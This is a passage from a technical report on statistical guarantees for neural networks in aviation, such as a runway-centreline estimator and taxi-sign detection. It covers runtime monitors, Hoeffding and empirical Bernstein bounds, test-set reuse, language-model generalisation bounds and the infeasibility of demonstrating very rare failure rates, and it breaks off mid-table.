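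The test used 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were absent from the training data. An output counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported one where there was none, or drew a box that overlapped the true box too little. In the table below, the first three columns of figures are percentages of all the test images, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
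|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image measures | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected so many correct outputs that the accepted ones were only slightly more reliable than outputs without monitoring. The image-measure monitor was barely better than chance. It rejected 19.1% of the images and caught errors on 4.1% of all images, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on about 3.9%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the false alarms make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

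The image-measure monitor was more useful on some deliberately degraded images. At medium severity, it rejected every image with defocus blur or random noise, including many that the network handled correctly. But with medium "frosted" blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught fewer than one in six of those errors. A monitor's measured miss rate therefore depends on which kinds of unfamiliar image its designers test.

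Cima and colleagues call for a careful estimate of the probability that unfamiliar data go undetected, because no generalisation guarantee covers such data. Even if only one image in 100 were unfamiliar and passed the centreline network's monitor, with squared errors as high as 25 m², those images could add 0.25 m² to the average squared error and roughly double it.

A monitor also changes the distribution to which the guarantee applies, because the aircraft uses only the outputs that the monitor accepts. Engineers should therefore run the monitor on the test set and calculate the development error from the accepted images. If the monitor rejects 500 of the 10,000 centreline images, the bound is calculated from the remaining 9,500. The safety case must separately cover what the aircraft does when the network's output is unavailable.

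## Computing the generalisation term

Engineers can calculate ε from a test set that had no influence on the network, or from the data that trained it. The calculation from a test set is short and gives a small ε even for a very large network. If engineers use the training data instead, they can train on every image they have, but ε must then allow for overfitting. For a large network, that allowance can exceed the largest possible error.

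### Hoeffding's inequality

The simplest formula for a test set is Hoeffding's inequality, published by Wassily Hoeffding in 1963. It applies to n independent scores from the same distribution, each between 0 and a known maximum R. With probability at least 1 − δ:

E_out ≤ E_in + R × √(ln(1/δ) ÷ (2n))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For the centreline network, R is 25 m², n is 10,000 and δ is 0.001:

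1. ln(1/0.001) is 6.91.
2. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.000345, whose square root is 0.0186.
3. Multiplying by 25 m² gives an ε of about 0.46 m².

The mean squared error in service is therefore at most 0.25 + 0.46 = 0.71 m², a root-mean-square error of about 0.85 m. Because δ appears inside a logarithm, increasing the confidence by cutting δ from one in a thousand to one in a million raises ε only to 0.66 m². Halving ε, however, takes four times as many images.

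The maximum R must come from the system's design, not from the largest error seen in testing. In the example, software limits the network's output to ±2.5 m and the operational design domain (ODD) limits the true offset to the same range. If both could reach ±10 m, the squared error could reach 400 m², and ε would be 7.4 m² even if every test score stayed the same.

### Using the variance of the scores

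Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every distribution of scores between 0 and R. In the example, the most variable such distribution has half the squared errors at 0 and half at 25 m², with a standard deviation of 12.5 m². The centreline network's squared errors vary far less, with a sample variance of 0.125 m⁴, or a standard deviation of 0.35 m². Normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m would give the same variance.

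The empirical Bernstein inequality takes advantage of a low variance. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove this version, rescaled here to a maximum of R:

E_out ≤ E_in + √(2V ln(2/δ) ÷ n) + 7R ln(2/δ) ÷ (3(n − 1))

V is the sample variance of the scores, and the logarithm contains 2/δ because part of the failure probability covers the estimate of the variance. In the example, ln(2/δ) is 7.60. The square-root term is √(2 × 0.125 × 7.60 ÷ 10,000), or 0.014 m², and the last term is 7 × 25 × 7.60 ÷ 29,997, or 0.044 m². They add up to an ε of about 0.06 m², which gives a bound of 0.31 m², equivalent to a root-mean-square error of 0.56 m.

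Most of this ε comes from the last term, which allows for large errors too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose the network missed by 5 m on about 7 images in 10,000. The test set would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing none of these images, yet they would add about 0.017 m² to the expected error. No valid method with this δ could therefore make ε much smaller than 0.017 m² for test results like these.

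The usual normal approximation falls below that limit. For this δ, it adds 3.09 standard errors to the mean, or only 0.011 m². The approximation is reasonable if there are no large errors, but the test cannot rule them out.

The table shows ε for different numbers of test images if the sample variance stays at 0.125 m⁴:

| Test images | ε from Hoeffding | ε from empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
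| 100 | 4.65 m² | 4.62 m² |
| 1,000 | 1.47 m² | 0.49 m² |
| 10,000 | 0.46 m² | 0.06 m² |
| 100,000 | 0.15 m² | 0.009 m² |

With 100 images the two inequalities give almost the same value, and with fewer images Hoeffding's gives the smaller one. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 640,000 images to match the empirical Bernstein result for 10,000. Engineers should choose the inequality before the test. If they want to calculate both and report the better result, they must use half of δ for each inequality.

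The empirical Bernstein inequality also gives different bounds for the two networks in the background section that had the same mean squared error of 0.25 m². The bound is 0.29 m² for the network that always misses by half a metre and 0.39 m² for the one that misses by 5 m on one image in a hundred. For metrics that score only 0 or 1, such as the indicator behind an exceedance rate, exact calculations give tighter bounds than either inequality, as the next section explains.

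### Choosing among models and reusing the test set

Both formulas assume that the test scores played no part in choosing the network. Suppose 100 networks are each exact on 99% of images in service and miss by 5 m on the rest, which gives each an expected error of 0.25 m². If they miss independently of one another, the lowest error among them on the test set will be about 0.19 m². Engineers who keep that network and report its score as though it were the only one tested will understate its error.

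Maurer and Pontil give versions of both inequalities that hold for K models at once, and therefore for whichever one the engineers choose. They replace ln(1/δ) with ln(K/δ) in Hoeffding's inequality, and ln(2/δ) with ln(2K/δ) in the empirical Bernstein inequality. For 100 networks with the centreline network's variance, ε rises from 0.46 to 0.60 m² with Hoeffding's inequality and from 0.06 to 0.09 m² with the empirical Bernstein inequality. Engineers can then pick the network with the lowest bound instead of the lowest average error, which favours networks with fewer large misses.

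This correction is valid if the engineers fixed all K networks before seeing any test results. It can fail badly if they test a network, use its score to improve the next one and test again, because the later networks depend on the test set. To keep the guarantee, K must count every network they could have produced under any possible series of scores.

The size of ε depends on how much the developers learn from each test. Suppose a separate certification team holds the test set, as Durand and colleagues propose, and allows at most ten attempts. The team reports only whether each network passed, and development stops at the first pass. When the developers build the tenth network, all they know about the test set is that the first nine networks failed on it. There are therefore only ten possible networks, so K is 10 and ε is about 0.07 m².

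If the team instead reports each mean squared error to three decimal places, each attempt has about 25,000 possible answers. By the tenth attempt there are about 25,000⁹ possible networks, and ε rises to about 0.63 m². If developers can look at the images that the network got wrong, the number of possibilities is too large for any useful correction, and they need a new test set.

### Retesting the version that flies

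A guarantee applies to one exact function from images to offsets. Engineers often change that function after training so that it runs fast enough on aircraft hardware. They may prune the network, which removes weights, or quantise it, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Even without compression, a different processor can change the function by rounding intermediate results differently. Delseny and colleagues list the effects of floating-point arithmetic among implementation concerns, but leave implementation outside their study.

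The effect of quantisation is hard to predict. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, quantised two language models that classify product reviews as positive or negative. According to their bound, the best version of each model with weights stored in 4 bits had an error rate at most about two percentage points higher than the original. Storing the weights in 2 bits greatly reduced performance. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, quantised a family of language models to 4 bits and had to drop the largest, with 12 billion weights, because it "failed to quantize properly".

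The simplest remedy is to convert the network first and test only the converted version, preferably on the processor it will use in flight. Some quantisation methods use sample images to decide how to round the weights, and those images must not come from the test set. The MLEAP Consortium shows verifying the converted network as a separate step in EASA's learning assurance process, after verifying the trained model.

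If engineers have already tested the original network, they can also bound how much the conversion changed its outputs. This comparison needs no labels, so they can use ordinary recorded flights from the operating distribution. The converted network's root-mean-square error is at most the original's root-mean-square error plus the root-mean-square difference between their outputs. If these are at most 0.56 m and 0.05 m, the converted network's error is at most 0.61 m, which is 0.37 m² when squared. The 0.05 m must be an upper bound with its own failure probability. Retesting the converted network directly would usually give a tighter bound.

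### Calculating a bound from training data

Hoeffding's inequality does not hold for the training score of a fitted network, because training adjusted the weights to reduce errors on the same data. Engineers can instead prove a bound that holds for every network training might have produced, including the one it did produce.

The crudest way to compute the generalisation term is to count the possible networks. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. With 10,000 training images, Hoeffding's inequality for that many models gives an ε of about 830 m², although no squared error can exceed 25 m². Researchers call such a bound vacuous because it is true of any network. Reducing ε to 0.46 m² would take about 32 billion images.

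A compression bound improves on this by giving simple networks a larger share of the failure probability. Before seeing the data, engineers fix a scheme for describing networks as strings of bits, in which no complete description is the beginning of another. They allot a failure probability of δ × 2⁻ᴸ to each network whose description has L bits. Under such a scheme these shares add up to no more than δ, however many networks there are. Putting this share into Hoeffding's inequality gives a general bound, which *Requential Coding* (2026) states before turning to a similar one for language models:

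E_out ≤ E_in + R × √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ (2n))

Here E_in is the training error and n is the number of independent training examples. If L is zero, the formula is Hoeffding's inequality for a single network fixed in advance. Every extra bit of description increases ε. A network that fits the training images only by memorising them therefore gets a poor bound, because its description must contain what it memorised.

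Even if engineers could compress the centreline network to 1,000 bits (125 bytes) without raising its error, this formula would give an ε of 4.7 m² for 10,000 training images. That is more than twice the 2.08 m² error of the network that always returns zero.

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds extend the same idea from single networks to probability distributions over networks. Engineers choose a prior distribution over weights before seeing the data. Training then produces a second distribution, for example by adding random noise to each trained weight. The bound contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions in place of the description length. This is the same measure of mismatch that the previous section applied to data. If the network still works when its weights are noisy, training did not have to specify them precisely, and the divergence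 can be small. The basic result covers the average error of networks drawn from the second distribution, so a further argument is needed to cover a single fixed network.

### Why the classical bounds fail for large networks

Older theory measures the complexity of a whole family of models. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of yes-or-no classifiers is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the best member of a family can match random labels on a given data set. If the match is almost perfect, a low training error is no evidence that a network has learned anything real.

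Large networks can do this, so the resulting bounds are vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the problem largely to the very large number of weights in modern language models, and adds that many standard PAC-Bayes bounds fail for the same reason. These measures describe what a family of networks could fit in the worst case, but real images are far from random, and training on them tends to find networks that do much better than the worst case.

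Some researchers tried bounds that depend on the size of the trained weights instead of their number. Bazinet and colleagues calculated one such bound for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It gave an upper limit of 3.8 × 10²¹ per cent on the network's error rate, which was 5.8 per cent on test data.

These measures can even move in the wrong direction. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) cites bounds based on weight size that rise as the training set grows, while the measured error falls. The MLEAP Consortium also warns that some measures of this type correlate negatively with generalisation. Engineers therefore can't assume that a vacuous bound still ranks networks reliably.

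### The best bounds for image classifiers

Useful bounds for deep networks began to appear in 2017, when Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes theory to derive an upper bound of about 17% on the error of a network that reads handwritten digits and had a test error of about 2.5%. By 2021, María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had a bound of about 2.3% for a network with a test error of 1.4% on the same digits. Both bounds apply to networks with random noise in their weights, whereas an aircraft would use a network without that noise.

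Newer methods certify the ordinary network. Bazinet and colleagues train a second, simpler model whose error is easier to bound, and measure how often the two models disagree on unlabelled images. The original model's error rate is at most the simpler model's error rate plus the rate of disagreement.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, use a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the most common label among the training images that look most similar to the network's last hidden layer. They divide the training data into five parts and repeat the training with each part left out. The bound on the final network's error is the sum of three bounds:

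- how often the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong on the part left out
- how often it disagrees with the network trained on the other four parts
- how often that network disagrees with the final one, which the researchers measure on further images without using their labels

The table compares the results. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

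| Task | Method | Test error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bazinet and colleagues | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Göring and colleagues | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Göring and colleagues | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| ImageNet | Göring and colleagues, with frozen features | 20.9% | 23.1% |

The ImageNet figure, the most impressive, is in effect a test-set bound. The researchers took a network trained on other data, froze it, built a nearest-neighbour classifier on its features and scored that classifier on about 10,000 held-out labelled images. Bazinet and colleagues' best result also relies on labelled data that their simpler model never saw. When they bounded the simpler model's error from its own training data, their best CIFAR-10 result was 28.1%.

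An ordinary test set would give an even tighter bound. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 labelled test images. With the same overall failure probability of 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality would turn Göring and colleagues' test error of 4.3% into a bound of about 5.5%, less than half their bound of 12.4%. Their method also covers only classification, so it could not bound the centreline network's squared error.

### The best bounds for language models

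A language model's basic score is its loss, which is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the word fragment, or token, that comes next. Early bounds treated each training document as one example, which left far fewer examples than weights. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a way to count individual tokens instead, although neighbouring tokens are not independent. They obtained the first useful bounds for language models in practical use, with up to 70 billion weights.

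Finzi and colleagues obtained a tighter bound with this approach by accounting for the variance of the loss, much as the empirical Bernstein inequality does. For a typical model, they estimate that ε adds about 1.8 to a training loss of about 2, for a bound of about 3.8 in natural-logarithm units. Random guessing would score about 11. A loss of 2 corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of 14%, and a loss of 3.8 to about 2%. The guaranteed performance is therefore far better than random guessing but much worse than the measured performance.

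The bound averages over the possible next tokens after passages from the training data, so it does not directly cover new documents. It also does not limit how often the model gives a false answer.

In Finzi and colleagues' experiments, the bounds improved as the models grew, provided the training data grew in proportion. *Requential Coding* describes a model through training data that a model generated, instead of through a list of weights, and its bounds improve with model size even when the amount of training data stays fixed at 2 billion tokens.

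Other recent bounds are only slightly better than random guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Random guessing would give 15.62, and the model's measured loss is 7.37. For Google's larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for random guessing and a measured loss of 6.43.

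The strongest results bound the accuracy of a model fine-tuned for a specific task. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) took an existing model with 4 billion weights and trained it by trial and error on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database-query problems whose answers a program can check. They then trained a second copy of the original model to imitate the trained one while changing very few numbers, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. Only these changes count towards the description length, because the original model existed beforehand.

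With a failure probability of 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the compressed model's measured accuracy, and 9 to 51 points above the accuracy guaranteed for the original model. The compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the original models' accuracy. The guarantee holds only if the original model did not depend on the training problems. It would fail if the original model had already learned from them, which is possible because some came from public benchmarks.

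Zhu and colleagues' bounds do not hold if the problems in service differ from those in training, so for a new type of problem the researchers propose collecting labelled examples that played no part in choosing the model. The description length then drops out of the formula, leaving only a Hoeffding term. With 4,096 such examples and the same failure probability, that term would be about two percentage points.

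### Machine-checked and formal bounds

A mistake in the proof of a bound, or in the software that calculates it, could make a certificate worthless. Bagnall and Stewart (2019), in *Certifying the True Error*, addressed this by proving their bounds in Coq, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. Their example was a small network that reads handwritten digits, with 240,000 training images and 40,000 test images. They calculated both kinds of bound for two versions of it, with a failure probability of one in a billion:

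| Bits per weight | Test accuracy | Accuracy guaranteed from training data | Accuracy guaranteed from test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.6% | 77% | 91% |
| 16 | 95.7% | 53% | 94% |

The allowance from the test set was 1.6 percentage points for both versions because it does not depend on network size. The allowance from the training data was 15 points for the 2-bit version and 43 points for the 16-bit version, even though there were six times as many training images as test images. The less accurate network looks much better when judged by the training bounds. Coq can confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the images were drawn independently from the operating distribution.

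The formal method from Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, avoids random sampling errors. As Clavière describes it, engineers divide the input space into regions and set a limit on the network's error in each. They then use a solver to try to prove that the error stays within the limit for every input in the region. The solver uses abstract interpretation, which calculates with ranges of values instead of single inputs. Where the proof fails, engineers divide the region further and add data.

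A successful proof limits the error at every point, which is much stronger than a limit on the average. However, the method is for functions with a few well-defined, bounded inputs, such as speeds and distances. Splitting the range of each number in a 512 by 512 colour image once would create 2 to the power of 786,432 regions. Engineers would also need to know how the true function behaves between their data points, and no formula gives this for a camera image.

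### When each route is worth using

For an existing large network, engineers should use a separate test set if they can collect one. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) similarly says that the best bounds on neural networks' errors remain significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary train/test split.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which studies models that grade other models' answers, presents it as a limitation that test-set bounds do not depend on a model's complexity. Two add-ons to a model, one described by a thousand bits and the other by a million, receive the same guarantee if they make equally many errors on held-out data. This is a drawback for researchers who want to know why some networks generalise better than others, but an advantage for certification, because the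 certifier needs a limit on the error of one particular network, whatever its size.

EASA's objectives allow both routes. In a presentation on the MLEAP project, EASA (2024) lists an objective to provide "quantifiable generalisation guarantees" and another to verify the anticipated bounds with the test data set. This verification is a weak check if the anticipated bound is loose. A bound of 830 m² from the centreline network's training data would pass easily because any test error would be lower, but only the bound calculated from the test set would be useful.

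Bounds from training data are most useful when few choices depend on the data, or when there are very many training examples. Suppose engineers have finished the centreline network but need to correct its output for the camera's exact position and angle. They adjust two numbers, each with 256 possible settings, to minimise the error on the 10,000 test images. Tuning on the test set would normally make it unsuitable for computing a bound, but here the bound only has to cover 65,536 possible combinations. If the corrected network's errors have the same mean and variance as before, the empirical Bernstein inequality for that many models gives an ε of 0.13 m² instead of 0.06 m². The bound rises from 0.31 to 0.38 m², which the engineers may prefer to flying another 10,000 approaches.

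## From average error to the chance of a large error

The empirical Bernstein bound limits the centreline network's mean squared error in service to 0.31 m². A landing system's designers also need to know how often the network will be wrong by more than, say, 2 m on a single approach. A limit on the average restricts how often large errors can occur, because too many would push the average over it, but the restriction is weak.

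### Markov's inequality

Suppose a score S is never negative, and a fraction p of inputs score a or more. Those inputs alone contribute at least p × a to the average, and the other inputs can't bring it down. The average is therefore at least p × a, which gives Markov's inequality:

P(S ≥ a) ≤ E[S] ÷ a

For the centreline network, S is the squared error, so an error of 2 m gives S = 4 m². The bound on the average of S is 0.308 m² before rounding, so errors of 2 m or more can occur on at most 0.308 ÷ 4 = 7.7% of approaches. This limit holds whenever the bound on the average does, and it needs no extra data.

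The average alone cannot give a better limit. A network that is exact on 92.3% of approaches and misses by 2 m on the other 7.7% has a mean squared error of 0.308 m², so it satisfies the bound. Using the fourth power of the error instead would give a slightly worse limit, about 8%, for test errors like the centreline network's. The fourth power gives large errors more weight, but it also increases the generalisation term, because the fourth power of a 5 m error is 625 m⁴.

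### Why engineers can't assume a normal distribution

The limit would be far lower if the errors followed a normal distribution. The table compares Markov's inequality with a normal distribution that has mean zero and the same mean square, 0.308 m².

| Size of error | Most that Markov's inequality allows | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m or more | 31% | 7.2% |
| 2 m or more | 7.7% | 0.03% |
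| 3 m or more | 3.4% | 0.000007% |

The two columns differ by a factor of about four at 1 m and about half a million at 3 m. A safety case that relied on the normal figures would therefore depend almost entirely on the assumption of normality, especially for the largest errors.

Normal distributions tend to arise when many small, independent effects add up, but a network's largest errors often have a single cause, such as mistaking a taxiway for the runway. When the Daedalean and FAA network located the vanishing point on unfamiliar runways, the 95th percentile of its error was 45 times the median. If the errors had followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the 95th percentile would have been only about three times the median.

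Test errors can look normally distributed even when large errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts, because the test may contain none of the unusual cases that cause them. Suppose that on one approach in 5,000, glare hides the centreline and the network misses by 3 m. A test of 10,000 approaches has a 14% chance of including no such case. Even if the other errors fit a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m perfectly, errors above 2.5 m would be about 350 times as common as that distribution predicts.

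### Counting large errors directly

A much better limit comes from using the exceedance rate as the metric. The engineers choose 2 m before the test and count the approaches with larger errors. Suppose they find none in 10,000 independent approaches. If the true exceedance rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. They look for the value of p that makes the chance equal to δ:

p = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) ÷ n

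With δ = 0.001, or 99.9% confidence, p is 6.91 ÷ 10,000, or about 7 × 10⁻⁴ (0.07%). Any higher rate would have had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a clean test. The same 10,000 images give a limit about 110 times lower than Markov's inequality did. This exact calculation also gives a lower limit than the general inequalities from the previous section, which would give 1.9% (Hoeffding) and 0.18% (empirical Bernstein) for the same result.

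If the test contains exceedances, engineers can use the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the exceedance rate at which the chance of seeing that few or fewer falls to δ.

| Errors above 2 m in 10,000 approaches | Upper limit on the exceedance rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% |
| 1 | 0.09% |
| 2 | 0.11% |
| 5 | 0.16% |
| 10 | 0.24% |

The difficulty is how much data lower rates require. Durand and colleagues describe a cargo airline with 35 small aircraft and more than 400 flights a week. The last column below shows how long such an airline would take to collect the required approaches, assuming 400 flights a week and one approach per flight.

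| Limit to show, per approach | Approaches needed without an exceedance | Time at 400 flights a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6,900 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 690,000 | 33 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 69 million | 3,300 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.9 billion | 330,000 years |

Accepting 95% confidence would cut these numbers by slightly more than half. Even then, a network that only just met the target would almost certainly fail the test. To have a 90% chance of passing at 99.9% confidence, a network would need a true exceedance rate about 66 times lower than the limit the engineers are trying to show.

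### The case against testing for very rare failures

Engineers met this problem in conventional software long before they considered neural networks for aircraft. Butler and Finelli described it in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using the same formula. A program that fails on a fraction p of its inputs will fail at least once in n inputs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the chance of failure in a ten-hour flight is 10⁻⁹, the average time to failure for one copy of the system is 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

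Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could fix each fault as they found it and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. They fitted a trend to published data on a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. According to the trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

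Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an assessor should believe after a test with no failures. If the assessor starts with no relevant knowledge and the system runs for t hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require a billion hours of operation without failure. They also calculated that if an assessor can test for only a thousand hours but wants an even chance of a million, the assessor must essentially have believed before the test that the system would run for a million hours without failing.

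A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour corresponds to roughly a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which Littlewood and Strigini considered a reasonable demand on one critical system among many. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they object to readers who credit them with a universal limit on what tests can show, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

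For conventional software, aviation relies on development assurance rather than failure probabilities. Development assurance is less convincing for a neural network, because the network's weights can't be traced to requirements. Engineers who want to show that a network has a very low failure rate need more than test results.

### Adding prior evidence

Assessors could also consider the development method's record, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a short record is weak evidence. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems in ten attempts, and assessors know nothing else about it, the eleventh system still has a 1 in 12 chance (about 8%) of missing its target.

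Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose a more careful way to combine prior evidence with test results, called conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and assessors rarely have grounds for that much detail. In the conservative version, they state only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some value. The calculation then assumes the least favourable probabilities consistent with that statement.

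Suppose assessors are 90% confident that the centreline network's exceedance rate is at most 10⁻⁸, and want to be 99.9% confident that it is at most 10⁻⁷. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of their belief lies just above 10⁻⁷, where a test with no exceedances is least able to rule it out. They would then need about 52 million approaches with no exceedance, compared with 69 million without the prior evidence. If they started 99% confident, they would need about 26 million.

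The assessors must also justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest using evidence from development, such as formal proofs that small disturbances to an image do not change the output. But such a proof gives little information about how often large errors occur in service, so it's hard to see how it could support a figure as low as 10⁻⁸. Zhao and colleagues also list the assumptions of independent demands and unchanging operating conditions as open challenges.

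### Adding redundancy

Redundancy seems to offer much larger gains. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written programs that vote on each output, so the system fails only when at least two are wrong on the same run. Each program runs once a second and fails on one run in a million. The system's chance of failing in a given hour is about 1 in 100 million if the programs fail independently, but could be as high as about 1% if they do not.

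Assuming independence therefore changes the result by a factor of about a million, but testers can't confirm the assumption at these failure rates. If two programs failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. Where failures are common enough to study, the evidence goes against independence. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

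### Simulation and importance sampling

Engineers can simulate far more approaches than aircraft can fly, and importance sampling makes better use of each simulation. They simulate the conditions in which failures are most likely, then reweight the results to match how often those conditions occur in service, as they did with the extra night images.

For example, suppose the network's error exceeds 2 m only when blowing snow covers the runway. Such snow occurs on one approach in 100,000, and the error exceeds 2 m on 1% of those approaches, so the overall exceedance rate is 10⁻⁷. In 100,000 simulated approaches in blowing snow, engineers would see about 1,000 exceedances. They could then divide the measured 1% by 100,000 to estimate the overall rate to within a few per cent, without 69 million flights.

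However, the engineers must know how often blowing snow occurs, and the simulated snow must affect the network as real snow does. They must also know that the network doesn't exceed the limit in any other conditions. Otherwise, they still have to show a low rate for all the other approaches, which brings back the original problem. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but add that doubts then shift to the test equipment, including the "oracle" that checks whether each output is correct.

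In 2023, Durand and colleagues used importance sampling to check their runway detector against its allowance of 10⁻⁴ failures per approach. They described each simulated image by two parameters, the angle of the approach path and the distance to the runway, and gave each a probability distribution. The procedure had four steps:

1. Run the network on a few simulated images and record which ones it gets wrong.
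2. Fit a simple statistical model that predicts the chance of failure at every combination of angle and distance.
3. Use this model to choose the most informative images to simulate next, and repeat.
4. Calculate the overall failure probability from the fitted model, with importance sampling.

The researchers stopped after 33 iterations to illustrate a network that misses its target. The estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the allowance. They suggest improving the network or using it only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the target in their example. They also recommend repeating the key simulated tests in real flights.

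The estimate has no confidence limit and covers only two of the many things that vary between landings. Each simulated image shows one distance, but a real approach passes through all of them and gives the network many chances to fail, so the estimate is also not quite a probability per approach. The real test images could not have made up for this, because all 3,488 came from nine flights. If each flight counts as one independent trial, nine flights without a failure would only show, at 99.9% confidence, that the failure rate is below 54%.

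### From missed images to missed warnings

*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposes using a classifier's generalisation bound, instead of its measured error rate, to calculate how often a hazard occurs, but does not work through an example. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through an example in the opposite direction, from the safety target to the error rate the network is allowed to have.

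Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when their aircraft is taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. The hazard analysis rates a missing warning as minor, because the pilots should see the sign themselves, and allows the network a failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system gives a warning if it detects the sign in at least six. A warning is therefore missing only if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If it misses each image independently with probability p, the binomial formula gives the chance of a missing warning:

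P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images the network misses. The result is 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, and the result then falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one image in ten could therefore support a system that fails about once in 20,000 operations.

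For the test, Pai allows a generalisation term of 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. With a failure probability of 0.001, the two-sided Hoeffding inequality then requires 26,393 independent images. A network that missed at most 10% of them would have an expected miss rate of at most 11.2%.

The weak point is the assumption that the 12 images are independent, since they show the same sign in the same light a moment apart. Pai acknowledges this, but argues that the assumption only serves to set the requirements and that verification must use realistic sequences. If glare hid the sign throughout one taxi operation in ten, the network would still miss only 10% of images, but the system would fail in 10% of operations, 500 times the allowed rate.

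Testing the whole warning function is safer. About 34,500 independent taxi operations without a missing warning would show, with 99.9% confidence, that the rate of missing warnings is below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per operation, however correlated the images are. The direct test needs only about 30% more operations than the image test, because 26,393 independent images would have to come from about as many separate operations. It is feasible here because the failure is minor, which allows a relatively high target rate. A target of 10⁻⁷ would again require 69 million operations.

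### Error limits for helicopter guidance

*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written in Turin with the helicopter maker Leonardo, sets limits on the exceedance rate of models that output numbers. Its example is a network that helps helicopter pilots line up with a runway. The network takes the last 12 seconds of flight data, sampled five times a second, and predicts how much the helicopter's latitude and longitude will change over the next ten seconds.

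Dalla Corte derives the error limit from a navigation standard that allows 0.3 nautical miles on approach. Because latitude and longitude could both be wrong, each may be off by about 0.2 nautical miles, or 370 m. The thesis then limits how often errors may exceed the chosen threshold, depending on the severity of the worst misleading output:

| Severity | Limit over the whole test set | Limit in each critical group of conditions |
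|---|---|---|
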